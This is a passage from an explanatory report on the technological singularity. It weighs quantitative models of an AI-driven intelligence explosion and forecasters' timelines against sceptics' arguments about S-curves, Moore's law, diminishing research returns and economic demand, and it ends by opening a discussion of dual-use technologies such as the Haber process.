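If the pattern in the right-hand column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not expect this, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, hardware has a top speed, and r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. They do not know how much progress is possible before then.

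The calculation starts from the present pace, so it leaves out any jump when automation arrives, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In one test of AI research ability, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. If future systems matched expert researchers while using tokens at the same rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. However, those 20 million would have to share the same computers for their experiments, and the equation ignores limits on computing and data.

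### How firm the estimate of r is

The estimates of λ and β come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in each. Their central values of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90 per cent range extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fits a probability curve to the range of r from 0.73 to 2.09 and uses it to calculate when the equation would reach infinity. The probability that r exceeds 1 is 74 per cent. If it does, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The wait can be this long because an r only slightly above 1 leads to an explosion eventually, but possibly not for decades. Li and colleagues stress that this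 and their other calculations are illustrations, not forecasts.

The estimate of λ is also a reason for some caution. Ord notes that economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. An estimate of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.64. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below 1 and there would be no explosion. This does not refute the estimate, since λ and β come from the same data and a lower λ might go with a lower β. But such a high λ suggests that something else may have been helping the researchers.

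One possible factor is computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some software improvements only help on large computers, so some of the gains attributed to research may also have needed more chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of chips would hardly grow, and r would be lower. Correcting other omissions would raise r. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run.

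Counting AI researchers as if they were interchangeable is also a problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing.

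The objection is good, but it doesn't clearly point to slower progress. If numbers cannot replace talent, making mediocre AI researchers cheaper achieves less than the equation implies, but making them more talented achieves more. Ord also notes that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could work on its intelligence as well. But he doubts that even unlimited efficiency would be enough for tasks with no clean way to score the answers, since much recent progress has relied on training with automatic checks.

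The result also depends on the length of the first doubling. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that efficiency grows three- to sixfold per year. Sixfold growth roughly matches Chan and colleagues' first doubling of 4.5 months. Threefold growth means a first doubling of 7.6 months, which would stretch the 17 months to about 29.

Even researchers who take the software explosion seriously disagree on whether it would sustain itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50 per cent for software alone. It gives higher odds to feedback through better chip technology (65 per cent) and through building more chips (80 per cent), though these loops are slower. Sceptics put more weight on the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

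### Adding the rest of the economy

A software explosion could also draw on progress outside software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software might help design better chips, which would run more AI.

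Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in each sector raise productivity in the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas. This can happen even if no sector's feedback is strong enough alone, so feedback from chips could make up for a value of r slightly below 1 in software.

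Kurzweil's 2001 model had similar loops, but he assumed spending would grow exponentially. In Davidson and colleagues' model, spending depends on the output the technology produces, so the equations can reach infinity at a finite date.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors automated, the simulation reached a mathematical singularity within six years, meaning that quantities such as economic output became infinite. Tasks that were hard to automate did not prevent this, as long as the automation of other tasks advanced fast enough.

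The six-year estimate is conditional on the automation, so the six years do not start from today. The estimate also comes from a simple simulation, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. The more useful finding is that modest automation outside software can make a large difference. Diminishing returns in software research would therefore not be enough to rule out an explosion.

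### What delays do to an explosion

Both models treat feedback as continuous, so they leave out Ord's condition that the length of each improvement cycle must shrink towards zero fast enough. The cycle is still long in AI research because the longest training runs take three months or more.

Li and colleagues added a fixed delay to Chan and colleagues' equation, so that the research workforce depends on the software of some months earlier. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. If the delay is three months, for example, the size of the workforce over the next three months depends entirely on software that already exists, so the workforce can make only a finite amount of progress in that time. The same is true of every later three-month period.

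Growth is still extremely fast. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. This is double exponential growth, the pattern Kurzweil expected from computing, but much faster. The proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so it would no longer apply if some improvements helped research immediately.

Some loops are indeed very short. Ord gives the example of an AI agent that rewrites its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Better methods for a main training run take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. He thinks the shortest loops would soon run out of improvements, because they change only a small part of what makes a system good at research. He expects the cycle as a whole to reach a minimum length, and describes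 how an explosion might then unfold:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycle shortens, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The cycle cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at the speed of machines.
4. AI approaches some ceiling, and the curve turns out to be an S-curve.

Only the second phase is faster than exponential. The ceiling might also be well below the limits of intelligence, since progress could stop at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. Ord doesn't find this very reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

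*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast the feedback can grow. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, using a number much like the one physicists use for nuclear chain reactions. When the number is below 1, the effects of an improvement weaken from one cycle to the next. But if companies learn from one another's improvements, AI research as a whole can sustain a chain reaction even when no single company can, so measuring r inside one company could be falsely reassuring.

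### From one date to a range of dates

Chan and colleagues' equation gives one date for each set of inputs, as if progress were perfectly smooth. Li and colleagues made it arrive in separate improvements at random times. They kept the central estimates and varied only the size of the improvements. As the software gets better, the average wait for the next improvement gets shorter. Without any delay, the time until the singularity then has this distribution:

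| Each improvement makes the software better by | Average, in months | 90 per cent range, in months | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

When progress comes from many small improvements, random variation averages out and the date of the explosion is quite predictable. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the explosion might come in seven months or take almost five years, even though every input to the equation is known exactly. Randomness affects only the timing, and whether an explosion happens at all still depends on whether r is above 1.

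The relative uncertainty of forecasts doesn't shrink as the date approaches. If the remaining time is uncertain by a third with three years to go, it is still uncertain by a third with three months to go. Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. If each improvement doubles software quality, a government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The calculation begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too short, so in this example the government would need to start before AI research was fully automated.

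It would also be hard to notice an explosion early. Ord shows that rising growth rates over a limited period cannot prove that a singularity is coming. Li and colleagues asked the easier question of how long an observer would take to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. Their observer has unrealistic advantages, seeing every improvement as it happens and knowing both the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be.

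If each improvement is 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer needs only nine, but these take 17.3 months and leave less than two months. By then progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start. A real observer would know much less, but might also have other evidence, such as direct reports from inside the companies.

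Li and colleagues also calculated the effect of a company moving some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the explosion. Growth would slow to an ordinary exponential only if the share rose with AI's ability, reaching 47 per cent when the software is ten times better than at the start and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times better. That would be a large sacrifice for a company in a race.

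### Current timelines

None of these equations gives the year in which AI will take over AI research. Forecasters estimate it by extending trends in AI ability or using their judgement, but their dates refer to different events.

Chan and colleagues extend the trend in AI's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. The evaluation group METR measures task length by how long skilled people take. The time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects that take people several months. Chan and colleagues don't claim that research would be fully automated by then, but if it were, their estimate of 17 months from full automation to a tenfold speed-up would put that speed-up near the end of 2029.

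*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes faster progress. In it, an AI company has a system that programs better than any person by March 2027, and the system's successors reach superintelligence around the end of that year. Some of the authors already thought it would probably take longer. At the end of 2025 they published a new model, which forecast the full automation of coding around the start of the 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier.

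Company heads have mostly named earlier dates than independent researchers. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026 he said that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Kurzweil made a similar comparison when he predicted that the new computers built in a single year in the early 2030s would match all human brains.

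At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic stood by his earlier forecast that AI would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50%. Both men need investors and staff to believe that powerful AI is coming, which is a reason for some caution about their forecasts, but they have also seen models that outsiders haven't.

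Genewein and colleagues, who work at Hassabis's company, say that AGI may come "perhaps within the next decade or less". Their subject is what happens afterwards, whenever AGI arrives. They set a high bar for superintelligence, which has to be more capable than large organisations of people, and describe four routes to it:

- making human-level AI larger
- finding a new kind of AI
- combining many AI agents into a collective
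- having AI improve itself

Even if r is below 1, superintelligence could still arrive through growth in computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold per year, through better chips, more spending and more efficient software. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. They do not assume that the trend will last, or that AI's abilities will grow in proportion.

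AI researchers as a group have been more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey from late 2023 in which the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The combined forecast for automating every occupation did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

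Survey respondents also assessed a version of Good's argument in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent, an answer that had hardly changed since 2016. These responses predate most of the recent progress in automated research, so they reflect researchers' past views better than their current ones.

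| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI at Nobel laureate level in many fields | 2026 or 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence | around the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's goal, October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI that completes research projects lasting months | mid-2028 |
| Altman, February 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | end of 2028 |
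| Hassabis, January 2026 | Human-level AI | even chance by 2030 |
| *AI 2027* authors, end of 2025 | Superintelligence | about 2034 |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Human-level AI | perhaps within a decade |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |

Altman's most recent comments give no date for the singularity. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In July he had said that it had already arrived, so he does not seem to have a fixed event in mind. He expected AI to invent things that people now consider impossible, but said he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

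He also said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if a company started full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help. He wants limits on how fast and how far self-improvement can go, so that people can still understand AI and predict what it will do. He doesn't think the limits need to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

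## The case that growth in computing and intelligence will slow

Kurzweil's forecast requires computing to keep getting cheaper for decades. An intelligence explosion requires AI research to keep producing large improvements after machines take over the work. Sceptics have disputed both assumptions since the early 2000s. Some predicted that particular trends would soon flatten, and most of those predictions have failed. Others argued that improvements get harder to find, or that cheap computing won't necessarily change the economy much, and those arguments have held up better.

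### S-curves and the factor of ten

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, thinks anything that looks exponential is the early phase of an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* he compares the spread of technologies to rabbits multiplying in a fenced field. Their population grows slowly at first because there are few rabbits, and slows again at the end because there is little room for more.

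He then tries to work out how much growth is left. When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by this proportion:

gap = p / (1 − p)

At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the gap between the two curves is 15 per cent, which Modis thinks is enough for most people to tell them apart. The ceiling is then between seven and eight times the present level.

Kurzweil had written that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis looked for the knee in past cases and placed it at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling. For example, cumulative US oil production had reached about 7 per cent of its expected ceiling by the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. A technology at its knee could therefore grow roughly tenfold, and at most fourteenfold, before reaching its ceiling, which is far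 too little for a singularity.

Modis's argument is weak where it assumes that computing is at its knee in this sense. He points out that an exponential has no knee, because the place where it seems to shoot upwards moves when the vertical scale changes. The curve would look just as steep if computing had reached only a billionth of its ceiling. The factor of ten follows only if the ceiling is already close, which Modis needed to prove.

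He also made forecasts that people can now check:

| Trend | Modis's forecast in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a microprocessor | Less than eight times as many as in 2012 | About 30 times as many by 2023 |
| Internet users in the United States | A ceiling of 72% of the population, already reached | About 92% |
| Internet users outside the United States and the EU | 33% within ten years | More than 60% by 2022 |
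| US economic growth | A progressive slowdown from 2013 | About 2.5% a year up to 2024, with no steady decline |

The 92 per cent figure comes from Fisher and Severini, who add that Modis had offered his Internet forecast as a rough notion, not a scientific result. The transistor comparison is between Intel's Poulson processor, which Modis cited as evidence for his S-curve, and Apple's M3 Max. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors in 2012 and the M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, an average of one doubling every 27 months. That is somewhat slower than the old two-year pace, but far from levelling off.

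Even the oil example no longer fits a single S-curve. US output fell for decades, as an S-curve requires, until companies learned to extract oil from shale. Annual production then more than doubled and passed its 1970 peak. The new technology had started a new curve, as Kurzweil says happens in computing.

Kurzweil made that argument in a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He complained that Modis had ignored the same point in Kurzweil's 2005 book, and he objected to Modis's examples. He said the number of people online has to level off because the population does, and that transistor counts apply to only one kind of computer. He also said road accidents and economic output have nothing to do with a law about information technology.

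Kurzweil is right about road accidents, but he can't dismiss economic output so easily, because his book contains a chart of US GDP growing exponentially. Modis refitted the data and found that, by a standard measure of error, an S-curve fitted about three times as well, though its forecast for the following decade was wrong. Modis was still right to criticize Kurzweil's method, because a high correlation doesn't show that a curve has the right shape. Two lines can be perfectly correlated even if one is almost flat and the other almost vertical.

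Modis also argues that the series of small S-curves sits inside a larger one, which eventually levels off too. Kurzweil calls this irrelevant, though he accepts that physics will eventually limit computing. In 2012 he estimated that the price-performance of computing could still improve by a factor of trillions.

Modis and Kurzweil therefore disagree about where the larger limit is. Modis's remaining factor of ten is a little over three doublings, which would take less than five years at sixteen months per doubling. Kurzweil's factor of a trillion is forty doublings, which would take more than fifty years. Price-performance has already gone well past Modis's limit. The average rate in Kurzweil's 2024 book implies that it rose about 300-fold between 2012 and 2023.

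This doesn't show that Kurzweil's ceiling is right, and past curves can't show it either, because the answer depends on whether the next technology exists. Kurzweil named three-dimensional chips as the successor to flat ones, and by 2012 manufacturers were stacking chips for memory and image sensors. Several years of flat price-performance, with no successor getting cheaper, would be strong evidence against his view.

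Modis's last argument, which doesn't depend on curve fitting, is that societies restrain trends that threaten to run away, sometimes without meaning to, as they did with road deaths and the spread of AIDS. He suggests that the environmentalists who fought nuclear power in the 1980s may really have been reacting to how fast it was growing. Kurzweil replies to this only by calling the examples irrelevant. Governments could slow AI down if they chose to, but the restraint Modis describes took years or decades to develop, and an intelligence explosion might allow only months.

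### Moore's law and the points on the chart

Other critics doubted the historical data. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been true, because people kept redefining it. In his original 1965 article, Gordon Moore wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and changed the doubling time to two years. Others later changed it to eighteen months, a figure Moore denied giving, and applied the law to processing power and then to prices.

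Chart makers also had some freedom in dating chips. A 16-kilobit memory chip could be placed at 1976, when it became available, or at 1983, based on how many Intel and its competitors were shipping.

Tuomi checked Moore's law against Intel's own processors. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33 months, and then about every 54 months in the Pentium families of the 1990s. The count then jumped, mostly because Intel had moved memory onto the processor chip. Despite these large departures from a regular law, the count rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling every 24 or 25 months on average. Moore's two-year figure therefore fits the whole period well, though it poorly predicts growth in any particular decade. The eighteen-month figure overestimates the count in 2000 by a factor of more than thirty.

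Tuomi's case on prices is weaker. By about 1990, economists who adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality had found that they were falling by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Tuomi converts this into a halving every 45 to 32 months, but the correct figures are 37 and 23 months. He also cites a study in which desktop computers became 41 per cent cheaper each year from 1994 to 1999, which means prices halved every 16 months, faster than in the popular version of the law he was attacking. But another estimate for the late 1990s gave only 17 per cent a year, and some methods even showed prices rising, so the results depend heavily on how economists adjust for quality.

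Kurzweil's 2003 reply to Tuomi, *Exponential Growth an Illusion?*, defended the exponential trend in price-performance. He argues convincingly that growth has been roughly exponential, but Tuomi has the stronger case on whether the doubling time is regular. This matters for Kurzweil's forecast because his 2045 calculation would give a date decades later if price-performance kept doubling every sixteen months instead of speeding up.

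The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the trend became clearer as he added more machines. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that a calculating device from 1901 had better price-performance than a computer from 2001.

A biased choice of machines could hardly have created the improvement in Kurzweil's chart, but it could easily have changed how steep the line is or whether it bends. The economist William Nordhaus later assembled a much larger set of machines for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He found that performance had improved by a factor of at least 1.7 trillion since people calculated by hand, and that prices per unit of performance had fallen faster than official statistics showed. Both results support Kurzweil against the charge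 that he made up the trend. But Nordhaus also found a sharp break around the Second World War. If the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart comes largely from a single jump in the 1940s, there is less reason to expect it to continue.

Lanier also pointed out that transport has not improved exponentially. Kurzweil said the law concerned the processing and movement of information, and that better communication had reduced the need to travel. This limit is reasonable, but it means the law does not support all of his forecast. Nanobots that travel through the brain's blood vessels need motors, power supplies and materials the body will tolerate, none of which is an information technology.

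The charge of selective evidence is most serious for a different kind of chart, which plots the time between milestones in the history of life and technology. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis's research supplied much of the data for such charts in Kurzweil's book. In the list of milestones printed with Modis's chapter, each date is the average for a cluster of events. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs therefore appears at 55 million years ago instead of 66 million. DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik all share one entry. Splitting up that entry or adding to it could make recent change look faster or slower.

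Modis calculated that if milestones kept accelerating exponentially, 2025 would contain more of them than the twentieth century. It did not, at least if a milestone has to be as big as the ones on his list. He preferred an S-curve, which implies that baby boomers will have lived through more change than anyone before or after them. That prediction has not been settled, but recent progress in AI makes it look doubtful. Neither curve affects Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he calculated from the cost of computing.

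### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, is about the software that human-level AI would need. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the argument according to where that software could come from:

- a detailed scientific understanding of the brain
- a copy of a brain, made without fully understanding it
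- an equivalent of a brain, built from scratch

Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they say that scientists who look more closely at a natural system usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Evolution has shaped each circuit in the brain separately, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer, so the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more about it. A copy of the brain would run into the same problem, because even a perfect scan doesn't explain how the parts behave.

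They also doubted that science advances on a schedule. Neuroscience had advanced through irregular discoveries, such as the finding that connections between neurons strengthen with use, and no one could have predicted the timing of those discoveries from a growth curve.

Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that if every circuit had its own design, the brain's design would take up an enormous amount of information. But the design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression, and only part of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, which scientists can learn once and apply many times.

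The genome's small size is a good answer to the claim that every brain circuit is unique by design, but a weaker answer to the complexity brake. The genome holds instructions for growing a brain rather than a description of the finished one, and short instructions can produce something that is very hard to understand. Much of what an adult brain can do also comes from experience, which the genome doesn't record.

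In another reply to people who thought software was not improving, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. This shows that software can improve faster than hardware, but the problem was exactly defined, and nobody could have defined as exactly what a program for general intelligence had to compute.

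Engineers eventually worked around the problem by training large neural networks on data, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had programmed or fully understood. AI systems can now write software, discuss almost any subject and prove theorems that people had failed to prove. Allen and Greaves's judgement that AI built from scratch was far off, and unlikely to improve quickly, is now out of date. AI Impacts had already noticed the weak point in their argument, which is that slow progress and a long way to go don't imply that researchers will miss a particular date. To show that they would miss it, Allen and Greaves needed some measure of how much progress was required and how fast it was being made.

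The complexity brake may still be real, but it now looks like a better objection to merging people with machines than to AI. A company can train a neural network without understanding the brain, but it probably can't extend someone's neocortex without understanding it.

More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose work Fisher and Severini describe, also argued that AI would get stuck. He reasoned that AI learns mostly from records of what people do, so it will imitate people and not surpass them where there is no clear measure of success. A related worry is "model collapse", in which AI trains on text that AI has written and its output deteriorates. The prediction that AI would get stuck has failed as a general rule. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers automatically, so a system can learn from its own attempts and surpass its human examples. Acemoglu's point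 still applies to tasks such as management, where there may be no quick way to tell whether a decision was good.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns are a more direct threat to an intelligence explosion. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, quotes a calculation by the technologist Ramez Naam, which assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Naam concludes that if a human team built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, that AI could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, so there would be no explosion.

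The 70 per cent comes from dividing the square root of 2, about 1.41, by 2. But by that rule a team with an intelligence of 1 could design only a mind with an intelligence of 1, and this team has built one with an intelligence of 2. If the same rule applies to both, the AI can solve a problem twice as hard as the team's, and its successor has an intelligence of 2.83. The next two generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4. Naam is right that his assumption rules out an explosion, but AI would still become twice as intelligent as the humans' best design. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, every generation would be twice as intelligent as the last.

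Whether growth slows depends on how quickly research gets harder in practice. The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The density of transistors on chips grew by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the growth rate achieved per unit of research effort, also fell in farming and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that it halves about every 13 years.

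Research effort in the chip industry rose 18-fold, but progress stayed at the same speed. This counts against Kurzweil's 2001 model, in which more spending makes progress faster.

The same evidence is weaker against newer models of an intelligence explosion, which already allow for diminishing returns. Because better AI also supplies more researchers in these models, believers in transformative AI don't have to expect research productivity to double rather than halve, although Fisher and Severini suggest that they would.

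The chip figures can even support the case against a slowdown. Growth of 35 per cent a year over 43 years amounts to about 20 doublings of density, or slightly more if the growth is compounded continuously. An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which corresponds to a returns parameter, r, of about 5. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of only about one third.

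| Research on | r implied by Bloom and colleagues | If AI did all the research and its workforce grew with the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | about 5 | progress would accelerate |
| The whole US economy | about 0.3 | progress would fade |

The figure for chips is probably too generous, since chip designers also benefited from better computers and from discoveries in other industries. Denser chips don't automatically mean more AI researchers either. Still, the evidence sceptics cite supports opposite conclusions in different fields, so they can't refute an intelligence explosion just by saying that ideas get harder to find. They have to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas in AI research rises faster than the workforce grows. The estimates for AI software are close enough to 1 that the sceptics could well be right.

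In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad includes diminishing returns in a broader case against the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth would have to stay fast through many rounds of improvement, which Thorstad thinks is so unusual for any process that defenders of the claim need very good evidence. He argues that growth is likely to slow because good ideas become harder to find, any one step that resists improvement can hold back the rest, and machines need energy and materials that are in limited supply.

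Thorstad also argues that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, each time a program's computing power has been multiplied by the same factor, its rating has risen by a roughly constant number of points. But this depends on the scale. A 400-point lead means that the stronger player is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker one, so steady progress in rating points means exponential progress in the odds of winning. Intelligence in general has no agreed scale, which makes it hard to say whether returns are diminishing at all. It makes "orders of magnitude more intelligent" just as hard to interpret, which is a problem for the people Thorstad is criticising.

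His objection is strongest against the philosophical arguments he discusses. Chalmers, for instance, assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. That might be true for one or two generations but not for the tenth. Researchers have tried to supply the missing evidence by estimating r, but their data come from a period when people did the research, so the estimates can't show how long the returns would last once machines had taken over. The objection doesn't depend on AI being unimpressive today, so recent progress hasn't refuted it.

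### Whether cheap computing would transform the economy

Economists have another objection, which could hold even if Kurzweil's chart were completely right. John Quiggin made it in 2005 and republished it in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*. The objection concerns the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price.

When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it. If its price halves and they buy exactly twice as much, they spend the same as before, and the elasticity is 1. If they buy less than twice as much, the elasticity is below 1 and computing takes up a shrinking share of their spending. Suppose computing starts at 5 per cent of all spending and its price halves every year, while spending on everything else stays the same:

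| Computing's share of spending | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| After 5 years | 0.9% | 5% | 23% |
| After 10 years | 0.2% | 5% | 63% |

Computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper in all three columns, but it comes to make up most of the economy only in the last. In the first column, its share becomes so small that further improvements barely affect the economy. Similarly, artificial light is thousands of times cheaper than in 1800, and people use far more of it, but it accounts for very little of their spending.

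Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) sets out tests for an economic singularity, a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. This could happen in two ways. Consumers might spend a growing share of their money on information goods, or companies might find it easy to replace workers with machines. Because machines can multiply without limit, the number of workers would no longer hold back output if machines were close enough substitutes for them.

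Each route should show up in economic statistics. Nordhaus tested whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether a growing share of income was going to the owners of capital, and whether information technology was becoming a larger part of the capital stock, among other signs. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, as they would before a singularity, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away.

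The tests are useful because anyone can repeat them and they measure effects on the economy instead of performance on a benchmark. Impressive AI doesn't change their results unless it also changes what people and companies buy. But the tests rely on data about past computers, which did some tasks very well and needed people for the rest. If an AI could do nearly all intellectual work, employers could spend money on it that now goes to wages, which make up more than half of national income in most rich countries. The elasticity could then be much higher than anything in Nordhaus's data.

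Even so, such an AI would not replace everything. If people still had to do some essential work, such as physical tasks that robots couldn't manage, that work would take up a growing share of spending and hold back growth. Davidson and colleagues' simulation suggests that automation might spread fast enough to prevent this, but it assumes the spread that Nordhaus looked for and didn't find.

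## The argument that powerful technologies cut both ways

The argument that technology becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful goes back at least to von Neumann. A fuller version has four steps:

1. A technology is powerful because of what it lets people do.
2. That power is largely indifferent to purpose, so the same ability can help or harm.
3. Technologies tend to get cheaper and easier to use, which puts them in more hands.
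4. Among enough people, some will want to do harm and others will be careless.

If all four hold, a more powerful technology will also do more harm unless people find a way to prevent it. Most of the dispute is about how to do that.

### Fertiliser and explosives

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

All plants need nitrogen, but nitrogen atoms in the air are bound in pairs so tightly that most plants can't separate them. Fritz Haber's process separates them and produces ammonia, which is used to make fertiliser. Carl Bosch, of the chemical company BASF, had a factory using the process by 1913. *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that about half of humanity depends on the resulting fertiliser for food.

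The same tight bond helps make explosives work. When TNT goes off, its nitrogen atoms pair up again, which releases energy. Chemists can turn ammonia into nitric acid and use the acid to make TNT. During the First World War, a British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it had relied on, but the ammonia factories kept its army supplied with explosives.

At the time, only a large company or a state could use the process. Ammonium nitrate, which later became a common fertiliser, is also an ingredient of explosives. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh filled a truck with it and blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people.

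Governments have restricted access to ammonium nitrate, which can be used to make bombs, without giving up its use as a fertilizer. The European Union, for example, bars members of the public from buying it in concentrated form but lets farmers buy it.

### How far the premises hold

The claim that any powerful technology can be used for good or harm is only roughly true. The smallpox vaccine is hard to use to hurt anyone, and sarin has almost no peaceful use, even though the German chemists who discovered it were looking for pesticides. The argument applies best to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computing and AI, which can help with almost any task.

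The cost of a powerful technology doesn't always fall far enough for it to spread widely. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because making the material for a bomb still takes large plants that are hard to hide.

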